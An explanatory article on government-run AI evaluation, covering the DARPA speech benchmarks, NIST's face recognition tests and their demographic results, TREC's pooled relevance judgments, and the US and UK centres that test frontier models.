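# Government-run evaluation of frontier general-purpose AI: strengths and limits

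## What a government-run evaluation of AI is

A government-run evaluation is a test of artificial intelligence (AI) systems in which a public body controls the tasks, the data or the scoring. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement laboratory in the Commerce Department, has run many such tests. It has tested speech recognisers since 1987 and later added search systems and face recognition software, each of which does one job. Since 2023 the US and British governments have also run centres that test general-purpose models, such as large language models, which developers build for an open-ended range of tasks. The most capable of these at a given time are called frontier models.

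A developer that evaluates its own AI model has a product to sell, so buyers and rivals have little reason to trust the results. A public laboratory has no competing product, and it can keep its test questions secret until testing begins, or permanently.

### The working parts

Such a test has six parts, and most arguments about public evaluation turn out to be arguments about one of them.

The first step in an evaluation is deciding what to measure. In metrology, the science of measurement, the measurand is the exact quantity to be measured. For a speech recogniser, it might be the share of words the program gets wrong when adults read English sentences into a particular microphone. Other tests target a construct, an abstract attribute such as reasoning ability, which testers have to infer from the results because nobody can observe it directly.

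The test data are the recordings, photographs or questions, together with the right answers. Their value depends on the developers not having seen them. Test data that the evaluator never releases to the developers are called sequestered. Contamination occurs when questions or answers get into a model's training data, which raises the model's score without any gain in ability.

The next step is to run the system on the test data. The evaluator can send the test inputs to the developers and collect their systems' outputs. Or the developers can submit a working program, which the evaluator runs on its own machines against sequestered data. This second protocol, called software submission, is much stricter because the evaluator never releases the data.

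The timetable sets when the material goes out, when results are due and how soon the next round follows. People and money cover the staff who collect and label data, the computers, and whoever pays for both. The referee is the body that applies the scoring rule, settles disputes over it and decides what to release, which may be a ranked table naming every company or a private report to a single developer.

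### The common task method

The pattern grew out of distrust of speech and language research. In 1966, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which advised the US government, published a damning report on machine translation. Its chairman, the Bell Labs engineer John Pierce, followed it in 1969 with a letter, "Whither Speech Recognition?", which argued that glamour and deceit blinded researchers as much as their funders. In *Emerging trends*, Church (2017) blames the report and the letter for a "funding winter" in speech and language research, and pays tribute to the official who ended it.

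That official was Charles Wayne of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's funder of long-range research. Wayne's answer to Pierce was to fund research only on condition that someone measured the results. *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) argues that no other sort of programme could have found funding at the time, at least in America. It dates Wayne's restart to the mid-1980s, but a biographical note in AI Magazine (2020) lists him as a DARPA programme manager only from 1988, a year after the first tests. His long career elsewhere in the defence and intelligence agencies may explain the gap.

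The method became known as the "common task". *From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science* (Liberman, 2016) defines a common task as an open competition built around a formal quantitative metric and shared training data. In an abstract for the 2011 annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), Mark Liberman, a linguist who had worked in DARPA programmes since the mid-1980s, traced the method to a wish to guard against fraud. In his view, a larger and unexpected benefit was that teams working with the same data and metric could quickly understand and borrow one another's ideas, and newcomers could join easily.

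The first DARPA benchmark test of speech recognition, in March 1987, shows all six parts in an early, rather rough form. Pallett (1987) set out the rules on behalf of the Bureau of Standards in *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests*. The contractor BBN had written 2,200 sentences like those a naval officer might use to query a database, and Texas Instruments had recorded people reading them aloud. Developers received about half of the recordings as training material. From the rest, Pallett chose 100 utterances by ten speakers whose voices were not in the training material, and another 100 by four speakers whose voices developers could use for training. BBN and Carnegie Mellon University received the test recordings in the last week of February, for a meeting in March.

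The original plan called for 1,200 utterances in each condition. In January the contractors, the Bureau and the DARPA manager agreed to cut the number, partly because the computers were so slow. When visitors read sentences to a system in person, it processed only three to five in half an hour.

Pallett's scoring rules were fussy, and they had to be. A sentence counted as correct only if the system recognised every word and added none. Developers could not drop from the total the sentences that their programs failed to parse. "Hong Kong" was one word, "Bering Strait" was two, and the date 1987 was three. Such conventions matter because the measure that became standard in the field, the word error rate, has a count of words as its denominator:

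word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words in the correct transcript

The 100 utterances by unfamiliar speakers contained 836 words, so a system that made 42 errors on them would have had an error rate of about 5%. A very bad recogniser can have an error rate above 100%, because insertions count as errors.

That first round fell short of what people now associate with NIST in two ways. First, the contractors scored themselves, each with its own software, and then passed their data to the Bureau. A uniform scoring program came later, and Pallett (1989), in *National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)*, lists it among the agency's recent accomplishments, along with further tests in October 1987, June 1988 and February 1989. Second, the test data were contaminated. Pallett barred developers from tuning their systems on the test recordings but let them rerun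 the material to show the effect of different designs, and he conceded that reuse on that scale amounted to training on the test. Some teams had also fitted their grammars to the full list of 2,200 sentences, including the test sentences.

The method's contribution is harder to measure than its admirers suggest. In their own account, "Human Language Technology" in AI Magazine, Liberman and Wayne credit ten DARPA programmes over forty years with the core technology behind automatic transcription and translation. But they attribute this success to clear numerical targets, strong multiyear funding and the common task method, along with growing stocks of data and much faster computers. There is no comparable history without the evaluations, so their effect is hard to separate from the rest. The change in research habits is easier to see. Church and Hestness recall that evaluation sections were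 unusual in papers in the early 1990s and usual a decade later. They have some reservations about this, and warn that evaluation can decay into "mindless metrics", with publication depending on the score and little interest in why a system works.

### The centres that test frontier models

The US centre, which has had three names in three years, began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, a unit of NIST with no regulatory powers. According to EA Crux Project's wiki entry *US AI Safety Institute* (2025), the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet jointly with its British counterpart.

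On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In its announcement, quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the department complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". In an opinion piece the next day, Carvao (2025) read the change as a shift of emphasis from safety to secure innovation. He found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, since Lutnick promised both to uphold national security standards and to stop standards from limiting innovators. The centre still continued testing, and it became industry's main point of contact in the federal government. SSTI, a US nonprofit that follows science policy, reported that the centre's brief was to write guidelines and make voluntary agreements with developers.

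By March 2026, CAISI's tests covered four areas, according to an update for NIST's advisory committee (NIST, 2026). CAISI measured general ability in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics. It led work across several agencies on cyber, chemical and biological capabilities that could help an attacker. It made quick assessments of new Chinese models, and it tested how easily an outsider could hijack an AI agent, meaning a model that acts through software tools. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, home to the older speech, search and face programmes, separately evaluates generated text, images, video and code. A statement that "NIST tested" a model could therefore refer to either group's work.

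In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on models not yet released to the public. Testing before public release, called pre-deployment testing, had no equivalent in the speech programmes, where the systems were research prototypes.

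The centre's latest change of name came with a government-wide change of vocabulary. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported that in late September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". NIST's long-standing topic page on AI is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017) and was last revised on 30 September. The centre's own page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far beyond human ability, but according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the order for now applies the new term to the same technologies that federal law already defines as AI.

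Lutnick's renaming came with a change of priorities, whereas CAISSI's opening duties repeat those of 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It is also to compare American systems with those of adversaries, search the adversaries' systems for backdoors, and guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. This last duty is advocacy and has little to do with measurement. The centre's place in the government may still change. On 12 October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that three of the centre's senior staff would move to the White House. The report relied on a single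 White House official.

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in November 2023, at the time of the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety. In February 2025, four months before Lutnick dropped "safety" from the name of the US institute, ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). They narrowed its mission to security risks, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crimes such as fraud, and removed bias and freedom of speech from its remit. UK AISI is one of the partners with which CAISI has a memorandum of understanding.

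### A face matcher and a general-purpose model

A face matcher takes two photographs and returns a number for how alike the faces are. The user sets a threshold, and the program treats every pair above it as the same person. A tester who knows which pairs show the same person can count how often the program accepts photographs of two different people and how often it rejects two photographs of one person. Those two rates give a buyer much of the information they need.

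A general-purpose model accepts almost any text, and often images, and returns prose, code or a chain of actions. Testers have no list of its uses from which to draw a fair sample. Many of its answers are neither simply right nor simply wrong, and it can answer the same question differently on two runs. The result also depends on the harness, the software around the model during a test, which includes its prompts, tools, memory and number of retries. A high score on a mathematics exam shows that the model did well on that exam, but it takes further argument to conclude that the model is good at mathematical reasoning in general.

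Church and Hestness anticipated part of this in 2019. They wrote that many papers in their field reported performance on a single task and dataset, while developers were moving to models such as BERT and GPT-2 and spreading the cost of training one model over many uses. They recommended judging evaluations by two old criteria from psychology, reliability (whether a repeat would give the same result) and validity (whether the score reflects what the tester means to measure). NIST could more or less take validity for granted when it was measuring the number of misheard words.

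An evaluation depends on who holds the model as well as on what the model can do. A model consists largely of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. If the developer publishes them, the model is called open-weight, and anyone with the hardware can run it. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 this way on 16 June 2026, and CAISI later assessed it. The weights of a closed model stay with the developer, and outsiders can use the model only through the developer's service, usually by way of an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. An evaluator who uses an API is therefore sending test questions to computers that belong to the company being tested.

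Face recognition companies guard their methods, yet they give NIST a compiled program that runs on NIST's machines. Trade secrecy alone therefore does not explain why no frontier developer routinely hands over its best closed model. CAISI has had to negotiate access. NIST reported that CAISI's memoranda give the centre privileged access to models before and after release, and a waiver of the terms of service so that its staff can try to break a model's safeguards. Developers also frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which NIST presents as necessary for a thorough test of dangerous capabilities.

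DARPA could insist on its evaluations in 1987 because it was paying the contractors. CAISI and UK AISI do not pay the developers whose models they test, and they need the developers' consent for early access. They also cannot count on having a fixed task, unseen data or a program they can run themselves. Which of the six parts of the older method carry over to a closed, general-purpose model?

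## How NIST tests face recognition software on hidden photographs

In NIST's Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), developers submit their software to NIST, which tests it on hidden photographs of millions of people and scores the results. In the first DARPA speech test, by contrast, the contractors held the recordings and scored themselves.

Until 2023 the programme was called the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT), and the old name still appears in most of its paperwork. According to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), the agency then split it in two. The Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) kept the tests of software that establishes identity, and a new Face Analysis Technology Evaluation took over those of software that judges other things about an image, such as its quality or the person's age.

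FRTE has two main tracks. The first tests one-to-one verification software, which compares two photographs to decide whether they show the same person, as when a traveller's face is checked against a passport. The second tests one-to-many identification software, which searches for a photograph in a database, called a gallery, and returns the closest faces.

### From signed agreement to published score

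NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021), which covers the one-to-many track, requires each participant to sign on paper and consent in advance to NIST publishing all its results under the participant's name. A participant can withdraw only before NIST receives its software. NIST agrees to protect the software as proprietary business information, not to share it without permission, and to run it only for the test or to repeat earlier runs in which errors turn up. The software must be stable, but it need not be on sale or in use.

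Developers then write their programs to a fixed interface. *Still Face and Iris 1:1 Verification Application Programming Interface (API)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2023) specifies the interface for one-to-one matching. The developer delivers a library, a file of compiled code that another program can call. One function loads any settings, another turns one or more photographs of a person into a template, and a third compares two templates and returns a similarity score. A template is a block of data that summarises the face in any format the developer chooses. NIST's own program calls these functions, stores the templates and selects which ones to compare. Because the code is already compiled, the developer does not have to explain how it works.

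A program that finds no face in a photograph still has to return a template, even an empty one, and the matching function has to accept it. This keeps developers from leaving difficult photographs out of the total, just as Pallett's rule kept speech contractors from dropping awkward sentences. NIST also reports how often each program fails to make a template.

NIST sets tight time limits. The program may take up to 1.5 seconds on a single processor core to make a template from a 640 by 480 pixel photograph, and up to a tenth of a millisecond to compare two templates. The comparison limit was five milliseconds until March 2021. The limits apply to the median time because NIST cannot control the slowest case.

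Before submitting, the developer runs the software through a validation package that NIST supplies, according to Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms*. The developer then encrypts the library and signs it with a cryptographic key whose fingerprint appears on the signed agreement. NIST rejects any file signed with a different key. Validation and testing can then be quick. In NIST's fingerprint test, which accepts software in the same way, the Japanese company NEC submitted an entry on 4 June 2026, and NIST finished validating it on 8 June and completed the test on 18 June, according to NIST's *FRIFTE E1N Report Card nec+0003* (2026).

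NIST keeps the photographs secret but publishes the test rules, and it sometimes lets outsiders comment on them. For a 2024 test on video, it took public comments on a draft test plan until the end of February and issued the final plan and validation package on 7 March. It sent report cards to the first-phase developers on 1 July and gave them until early September to try again, according to NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024).

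FRTE runs all year, which NIST says fits the way companies develop software. A developer may submit to a track only once every four calendar months. This interval also limits how much developers can learn about the hidden photographs from published scores. A developer who could submit daily might use the scores to tune its program to the photographs without seeing them. According to NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), the agency admits developers to the one-to-many track only after they have shown high accuracy in one-to-one matching. Under NIST policy, the one-to-one edition of *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) listed no more than two algorithms per developer.

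### The photographs

For the 2018 round of search tests, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka assembled a main dataset of 26.6 million police mugshots of 12.3 million people, drawn from an operational collection that ran from 2000 to 2017 (*Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, 2018). They removed photos of tattoos, profile views and pictures without a face, and reviewed the rest by hand. Smaller sets held 3.2 million webcam images, 2.5 million pictures by press and amateur photographers, and 90,000 faces cropped from surveillance-style video.

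FRTE's test photographs include mugshots of people under arrest and pictures of people applying for a visa or crossing a border. NIST could hardly publish such collections, so it has a privacy reason for keeping them secret, apart from the needs of the test. It does offer a small sample, Special Database 32, for download.

Developers never receive NIST's test photographs or the list of which ones show the same person, so they cannot train on them, and NIST does not retrain their programs on them. Memorising individual people would be little use, because the software works by converting any face into numbers, and most of the faces it processes in service are new to it. Some people in a company's own training photographs may also appear in NIST's collection, and hiding the test photographs cannot prevent this.

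Because the photographs are secret, NIST can also reuse them. In 2018 it could rebuild the dataset used in its 2014 report and run new software on the same test. A public test set that old would already have ended up in training data.

### Two error rates and a threshold

Each developer chooses its own scale for similarity scores, so a score of 0.7 from one program and 0.7 from another have nothing in common. The threshold, T, is a point on that scale. A genuine pair is two photographs of one person, and an impostor pair is two photographs of different people. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, define the two rates as follows:

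false match rate at T = impostor pairs scoring T or higher ÷ all impostor pairs

false non-match rate at T = genuine pairs scoring below T ÷ all genuine pairs

Suppose a tester has photographs of 10,000 different people. Pairing each photograph with every other gives 10,000 × 9,999 ÷ 2, or just under 50 million impostor pairs. At a tenth of a millisecond per pair, one processor core can compare them all in less than an hour and a half. The tester sorts the scores and sets the threshold so that only the 50 highest reach it, which is a false match rate of one in a million. The tester then runs 10,000 genuine pairs, and 20 score below the threshold, so the false non-match rate is 20 ÷ 10,000, or 0.2%.

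A lower threshold would correctly match some of those 20 people but also let in more impostors, so one error rate is not enough to judge a program. NIST sets a separate threshold for each program so that all of them have the same false match rate, and then compares the misses. Sample size also matters, because chance alone would typically move a count of 20 misses by four or five from one sample to the next. A program with 18 misses would therefore not be clearly better.

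The choice of impostors also affects the result. Two randomly chosen people often differ in age, sex or race, which makes them easy to tell apart. Grother and colleagues cite a study for the Department of Homeland Security in which impostors of the same age, sex and race produced about a hundred times as many false matches as random pairs. So even for face matching, a tester has to specify exactly what is being measured.

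Searching a large gallery is harder than comparing two photographs. If a program treats a search of 12 million people as 12 million separate comparisons, a false match rate of one in a million gives 12 wrong candidates per search on average. To limit false alarms to one search in a thousand, the rate per comparison would have to fall to about one in 12 billion. For some programs, however, the false alarm rate hardly depends on the size of the gallery, so NIST measures searches directly.

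### Accuracy from 2013 to 2026

The rebuilt 2014 test had a gallery of 1.6 million people. It let Grother and colleagues compare the best algorithms of October 2013 with those of June 2018 on the same photographs.

| How a search could fail | Best algorithm, October 2013 | Best algorithm, June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| The right person was not in first place | 4.1% | 0.23% |
| The right person was not in the top 20 | 2.9% | 0.15% |
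| The right person scored below a threshold set for one false alarm in 1,000 searches | 9.7% | 1.6% |

About 95% of the searches that had failed in 2013 now put the right person first. At least 28 developers had algorithms that beat the best one from 2013. Failures fell by less, about sixfold, when a match also had to clear a strict confidence threshold.

Grother and colleagues credit open evaluations with helping the field progress, but they attribute this jump to convolutional neural networks, a type of machine learning model that had replaced the older methods. Between 2010 and 2013, when the same agency ran the same kind of test, NEC cut its misses by only about 30% and the other active developers cut theirs by around 10%. The evaluation is much better evidence of how much the software improved than of why it improved.

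On the newer and harder set of 12 million people, the leading Microsoft algorithm failed to put the right person first in 0.45% of searches, compared with 0.27% when the gallery held 640,000 people. Grother and colleagues fitted a power law, in which misses grow in proportion to gallery size raised to a small exponent, 0.17 for this algorithm. A gallery almost 19 times as large should therefore produce about 1.65 times as many misses (19 to the power 0.17), and it did. Searching a national database is practical only because errors grow this slowly.

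But when NIST set a threshold that allowed one false alarm in 1,000 searches, the same Microsoft algorithm missed 15.8% of the people who were in the gallery. In most of these misses, it ranked the right person first, but with a score below the threshold. NIST recommends the ranking measure for police investigations, where a person reviews the candidates, and the threshold measure for automated uses such as boarding an aircraft. The difference between 0.45% and 15.8% is a good reason to distrust any advertised accuracy figure given without explaining how it was measured.

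Other errors came from aging and family resemblance. When the gap between photographs grew from two years to 18, the miss rate for Microsoft's algorithm rose from 0.32% to 1.6%, and the rate for an algorithm from another company, Rank One, rose from 2.1% to 15.4%. All five algorithms that NIST tested on twins mistook identical twins for each other, and they also mostly failed to distinguish fraternal twins of the same sex.

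Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* describes the improvements in one later update of the search results as incremental. In that update, an algorithm from the French company Idemia correctly matched 99.88% of 12 million mugshot faces. NIST had by then evaluated more than 300 algorithms from over 100 developers. In a more recent update on one-to-one matching, the leading places were largely the same as in the previous report, apart from a strong new algorithm from ROC, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

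Developers advertise their NIST rankings. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its algorithm had achieved top performance in the latest one-to-many benchmark. According to ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026), the company claimed first place in every mugshot scenario, including one with a gallery of 12 million, and over 40% fewer errors on visa photographs than its 2025 submission. The company chose which results to announce, but NIST publishes the full tables, so a rival or a buyer can check the claims.

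### Errors by race, sex and age

In 2019 NIST used the same testing method on a politically charged question, whether face recognition is less accurate for some demographic groups. Earlier studies had found that software for guessing a person's sex from a photograph did badly on black women. People widely cited those studies as evidence against face recognition, which is a different task. Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images came from US mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. Only the mugshots had race labels. For the other images, the team used country of birth as a proxy for race and restricted the analysis to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration.

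NIST kept the threshold fixed across groups, which many academic studies had not done. Suppose a program at a single threshold wrongly matches 1 in 100,000 pairs of photos of different people in one group and 1 in 1,000 in another. A researcher who gives the second group a higher threshold can bring both rates to 1 in 100,000 and then compare only the missed matches. The results would omit the hundredfold gap in false matches that would still exist at an airport, where the machine uses one threshold for everybody.

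The rate of false positives, in which the software confuses two people, often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. The rate of false negatives, in which it fails to recognise someone, usually varied by a factor of less than 3. On the good-quality application photographs, false positive rates were highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men in one-to-one matching, and children and the elderly also had more. In the US mugshots, American Indians had the highest false positive rates.

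Some algorithms did not fit the pattern. Several developed in China had low false positive rates on East Asian faces. In one-to-many searches, algorithms from a few developers, including Idemia and NEC, had no detectable differences in false positives between demographic groups.

Both sides in the argument over face recognition cited the study as support. *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, stressed that the most accurate search algorithms had "undetectable" differences. Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics* reported that the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, a prominent critic of the technology, called the study a "comprehensive rebuttal" of claims that bias was no longer an issue. ITIF was right about a few search algorithms, but that does not help someone whose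 local police force bought a different one. Buolamwini's reading fits most of the algorithms, although the exceptions show that large gaps are not inevitable.

Patrick Grother, who leads the testing, and his colleagues refused to average results across algorithms, which they compared to averaging the temperatures of Montreal and Miami. They advised owners to know the error rates of their own software. The consequences of an error also depend on how the software is used. Grother said in a NIST release that someone whose phone fails to recognise them can try again, whereas a false positive in a search puts the wrong person on a list for further scrutiny.

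The study also exposed a weakness in NIST's tests. NIST had given developers of one-to-one software demographic data since 2017, but the tests still mainly encouraged them to reduce misses overall. Grother and colleagues planned to report results in a way that would push developers towards equal false positive rates. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* now has a table for one-to-one algorithms, in which each program gets one threshold, set for an overall false match rate of 3 in 100,000. The table gives the best and worst rates among groups that NIST defines by region of birth, age and sex. It also gives the ratio between those rates, so developers can now compete on that ratio as they do on accuracy.

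### Limits of a good score

Companies submit prototypes, which may differ from the products they sell. The German company Cognitec put its submitted algorithm into its products but kept adjusting their balance between accuracy and speed, according to Biometric Update's *Cognitec reports biometric identification success in NIST facial recognition testing*. NIST can partly address this problem by testing systems already in use. It agreed to do so for US Customs and Border Protection, whose airport system used an NEC algorithm, according to Biometric Update's *NIST rolls up its sleeves to test facial recognition*.

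Most FRTE photographs are better than those taken in the field. In the one-to-many edition of its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020), NIST warned that the low error rates came mostly from excellent mugshots, taken of cooperative subjects with an attendant present, and that accuracy would decline under other conditions. Grother and colleagues answered a similar complaint in 2019 by noting that they had found large differences in false positives even on good photographs, and that they had included border crossing images taken by agents in a hurry. Some agencies do work with mugshots and visa portraits, so for them the test is close to field conditions.

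Leaving out the camera is harder to defend. Grother acknowledged that the tests do not focus on cameras, which he called "an influential variable", and advised officials to run their own tests with the actual equipment (NIST, 2021). The Department of Homeland Security has tested whole systems by sending volunteers through working gates. In its first rally, some systems failed to capture usable data up to 20% of the time, according to Biometric Update's *NIST and DHS Biometric Technology Center expecting significant accuracy gains*. If a gate with a 20% capture failure rate used software with a false non-match rate of 0.2%, it would fail about 20.2% of legitimate travellers on the first attempt, and FRTE results would include almost none of those failures.

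FRTE also reveals little about why a program errs. In 2019 Grother and colleagues did not try to relate errors to skin tone, partly because they would have needed another algorithm to estimate it, and that algorithm might itself have been biased. They found that black people had the lowest false negative rates in the US mugshots, but could not rule out that this was because less time had passed between their photographs. The results for Chinese developers suggest that training data matter. NIST now lists under-representation in training data as one possible cause of false positives and poor lighting as one cause of false negatives. Finding the cause in a particular program would require access to its training data and its inner workings, which the compiled library hides.

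Entry is also voluntary. In 2018, most academic groups and several companies that claimed to do face recognition did not enter, so the tables do not rank the whole field.

### Why software submission works here

The interface can be this simple because the task is simple. All face matchers have the same kind of input and output, so NIST can write one testing program for hundreds of competing products. Templates are also small. The most accurate algorithm of 2018 produced templates of 1,024 bytes. NIST ran the whole 2018 round on ordinary server processors, without the graphics chips that developers use to train neural networks.

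Developers have good reasons to take part. NIST doesn't charge them, though they pay for the engineering needed to fit their software to the interface. Public and private buyers often expect a NIST result as a minimum, and sometimes explicitly require one in contracts. Submitting only compiled code protects a company's methods well enough if the company trusts NIST to keep its promises. The developer of a closed frontier model would be handing over a far larger and more valuable program that needs much more specialised hardware.

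The pace of testing also suits face recognition. Companies may submit only every four months, so a test that takes weeks is tolerable. Because the task stays the same, NIST could compare programs written almost five years apart.

Above all, NIST knew who was in each photograph before the test began, because police and immigration files recorded it. Scoring therefore needed no judgement about whether an answer was good. By 2018, mistakes in those files had begun to matter, because the best algorithms put the right person among the top 50 candidates so reliably that their remaining failures were about as rare as the clerical errors. Grother and colleagues also found a few people in the 2014 set under more than one identity, so a program that correctly matched their photographs was marked as making a false positive.

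## How NIST tests search systems with answers judged after submission

The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), NIST's yearly evaluation of search systems since 1992, has people judge the results after the systems have finished searching. If the task is to find out why a ferry company went bankrupt, for example, there is no existing record of which of a million news articles would help, so someone has to read articles and decide. Unlike developers in FRTE, participants keep their software and run it on their own machines. They cannot train on the answers, which do not exist until after the deadline.

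TREC began with Charles Wayne, the DARPA manager behind the speech tests. According to *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010), Wayne asked Donna Harman of NIST in 1990–91 to help build a large test collection for a DARPA programme on text. Harman suggested releasing the data to everyone and holding a workshop to compare techniques. The first TREC had about 750,000 documents, while the largest collection in common use at the time had about 12,000.

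### From topic to answer key

A TREC test collection consists of documents, topics and relevance judgments. A topic describes what somebody wants to know. In the news collections of the mid-1990s, a topic typically had a title of two or three words, a one-sentence description and a paragraph on what would count as relevant.

Ellen Voorhees of NIST describes the procedure in her slides *Philosophy of IR Evaluation* (IR is information retrieval, the research field behind search engines). NIST's assessors write the topics. Each participant runs its system on the documents and returns a ranked list of the top 1,000 for every topic, called a run. NIST then merges the first 100 or so documents from each run into a pool, removes duplicates and sorts the pool by document number, which hides which system found a document and how highly it ranked it. An assessor reads every document in the pool and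 marks it relevant or not relevant. NIST treats all documents outside the pool as not relevant.

Pooling greatly reduces the number of documents assessors have to judge. The news collection for TREC-8, the eighth conference, had 528,155 documents, and assessors judged about 2,500 of them for each of 50 topics. That made 125,000 judgments in all, or roughly a year's work for one person at a minute each. Judging every document for every topic would have taken 26 million.

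The participants help to build the test, since their systems determine what the assessors read. NIST's slides *shared data and community evaluations* describe this as part of the original design. After the judging, NIST releases the judgments so that researchers can keep using the collection, whereas FRTE's photographs stay secret.

The drawback is that NIST has less control over how participants produce their results. Its reports classify runs as automatic or manual, depending on whether a person helped write the queries, but NIST cannot watch systems running in participants' own laboratories.

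### Average precision

Precision is the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the system retrieved. Both ignore the order of the results, which matters to anyone reading a list from the top. TREC's main measure for ranked lists is average precision, which accounts for order. The Stanford NLP Group's online textbook defines it as the average of the precision values at each point in the list where a relevant document appears.

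Suppose a topic has three relevant documents, and a system puts them at ranks 1, 3 and 6. Precision is 1/1 at rank 1, 2/3 at rank 3 and 3/6 at rank 6:

average precision = (1 + 0.67 + 0.50) ÷ 3 = 0.72

A system that put the same three documents at ranks 8, 9 and 10 would score only 0.22. According to *Common Evaluation Measures*, a guide to TREC's scoring program, a relevant document that the system never retrieves counts as zero. The first system's score would fall from 0.72 to 0.54 if the assessors found a fourth relevant document that it had missed. A system's score therefore depends on how many of the relevant documents the assessors have found.

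The mean average precision, or MAP, is the average of the scores over all the topics. The Stanford textbook's example of a good system at TREC-8 had a MAP of only about 0.26.

### When assessors disagree

Voorhees argues that test collections can still be used to compare search systems even though relevance judgments vary between assessors, and even for one assessor over time. Critics of test collections most often object that relevance is a matter of opinion. To test whether this affects comparisons, she ranked the competing systems by MAP using different combinations of three independent sets of judgments for 48 TREC-4 topics, then measured how closely the rankings agreed.

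She measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair of systems in the same order and −1 when one ranking is the reverse of the other. Without ties, the share of pairs that change places is (1 − tau) ÷ 2. A NIST slide gives a mean tau of 0.938, so about 3% of pairs changed places on average.

*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) lists Voorhees's correlation as 0.890, which would mean that between 5% and 6% of pairs of systems changed order. It gives the overlap between her assessors' choices of relevant documents as only 0.36. Even with the lower correlation, the ranking of systems was far more stable than the judgments behind it. A strict assessor lowers nearly every system's score, and individual quirks tend to cancel out over 48 topics.

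Parry and colleagues repeated the experiment on a TREC collection from 2019, where stability was less likely. Its documents were short passages, its topics were questions with no explanation, and its assessors had used four grades of relevance. Eight academics made the new judgments, two for each topic. The overlap fell to 0.15, but tau was 0.897.

The overall figure does not show some large drops. Closed language models, and systems trained to imitate them, often ranked lower under the new judgments. Parry and colleagues suspect that years of development against one collection had fitted systems to its original assessors' opinions. They also scored their human judges as if they were search systems and got a ceiling of about 0.81 on nDCG@10, which rates the order of the top ten results on a scale from 0 to 1. The best systems already scored between 0.78 and 0.80. Above the ceiling, a higher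 score might only show a closer fit to one set of opinions, so Parry and colleagues argue that test collections can expire.

### Relevant documents outside the pool

Pooling also assumes that the systems together have found enough of the relevant documents. Zobel (1998), in *How Reliable are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?*, concluded that TREC's comparisons between systems appeared reliable but that TREC overestimated recall. If half the relevant documents never reach the pool, a system that finds most of the known ones looks much more thorough than it is.

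Zobel scored each run as usual, then again after deleting from the answer key the relevant documents that only that run had contributed. The difference shows how a new system, whose results were not added to the pool, might fare. On average, scores changed by 0.5% for TREC-5 and 2.2% for TREC-3. A change of assessor can move scores by about as much, so the researchers considered the collections fair to new systems. Zobel also found that quality fell sharply when he cut the pool to the top 10 documents from each run, but not when he cut it to the top 50.

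By 2005 the collections had grown too large for that reassurance to hold. Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections*, compared collections of different sizes. The last column of the table shows the results of a stricter form of Zobel's test, which removes the documents that only one team contributed.

| Collection | Documents | Judged per topic | Share of judged documents that were relevant | Average change in score |
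|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-8, mostly news | 528,155 | 2,508 | 5.4% | 0.8% |
| AQUAINT news, 2005 | 1,033,461 | 756 | 17.4% | 3.2% |
| Web pages, 2004 | 25 million | 1,189 | 18.3% | 9.6% |
| Web pages, 2005 | 25 million | 906 | 23.0% | 3.9% |

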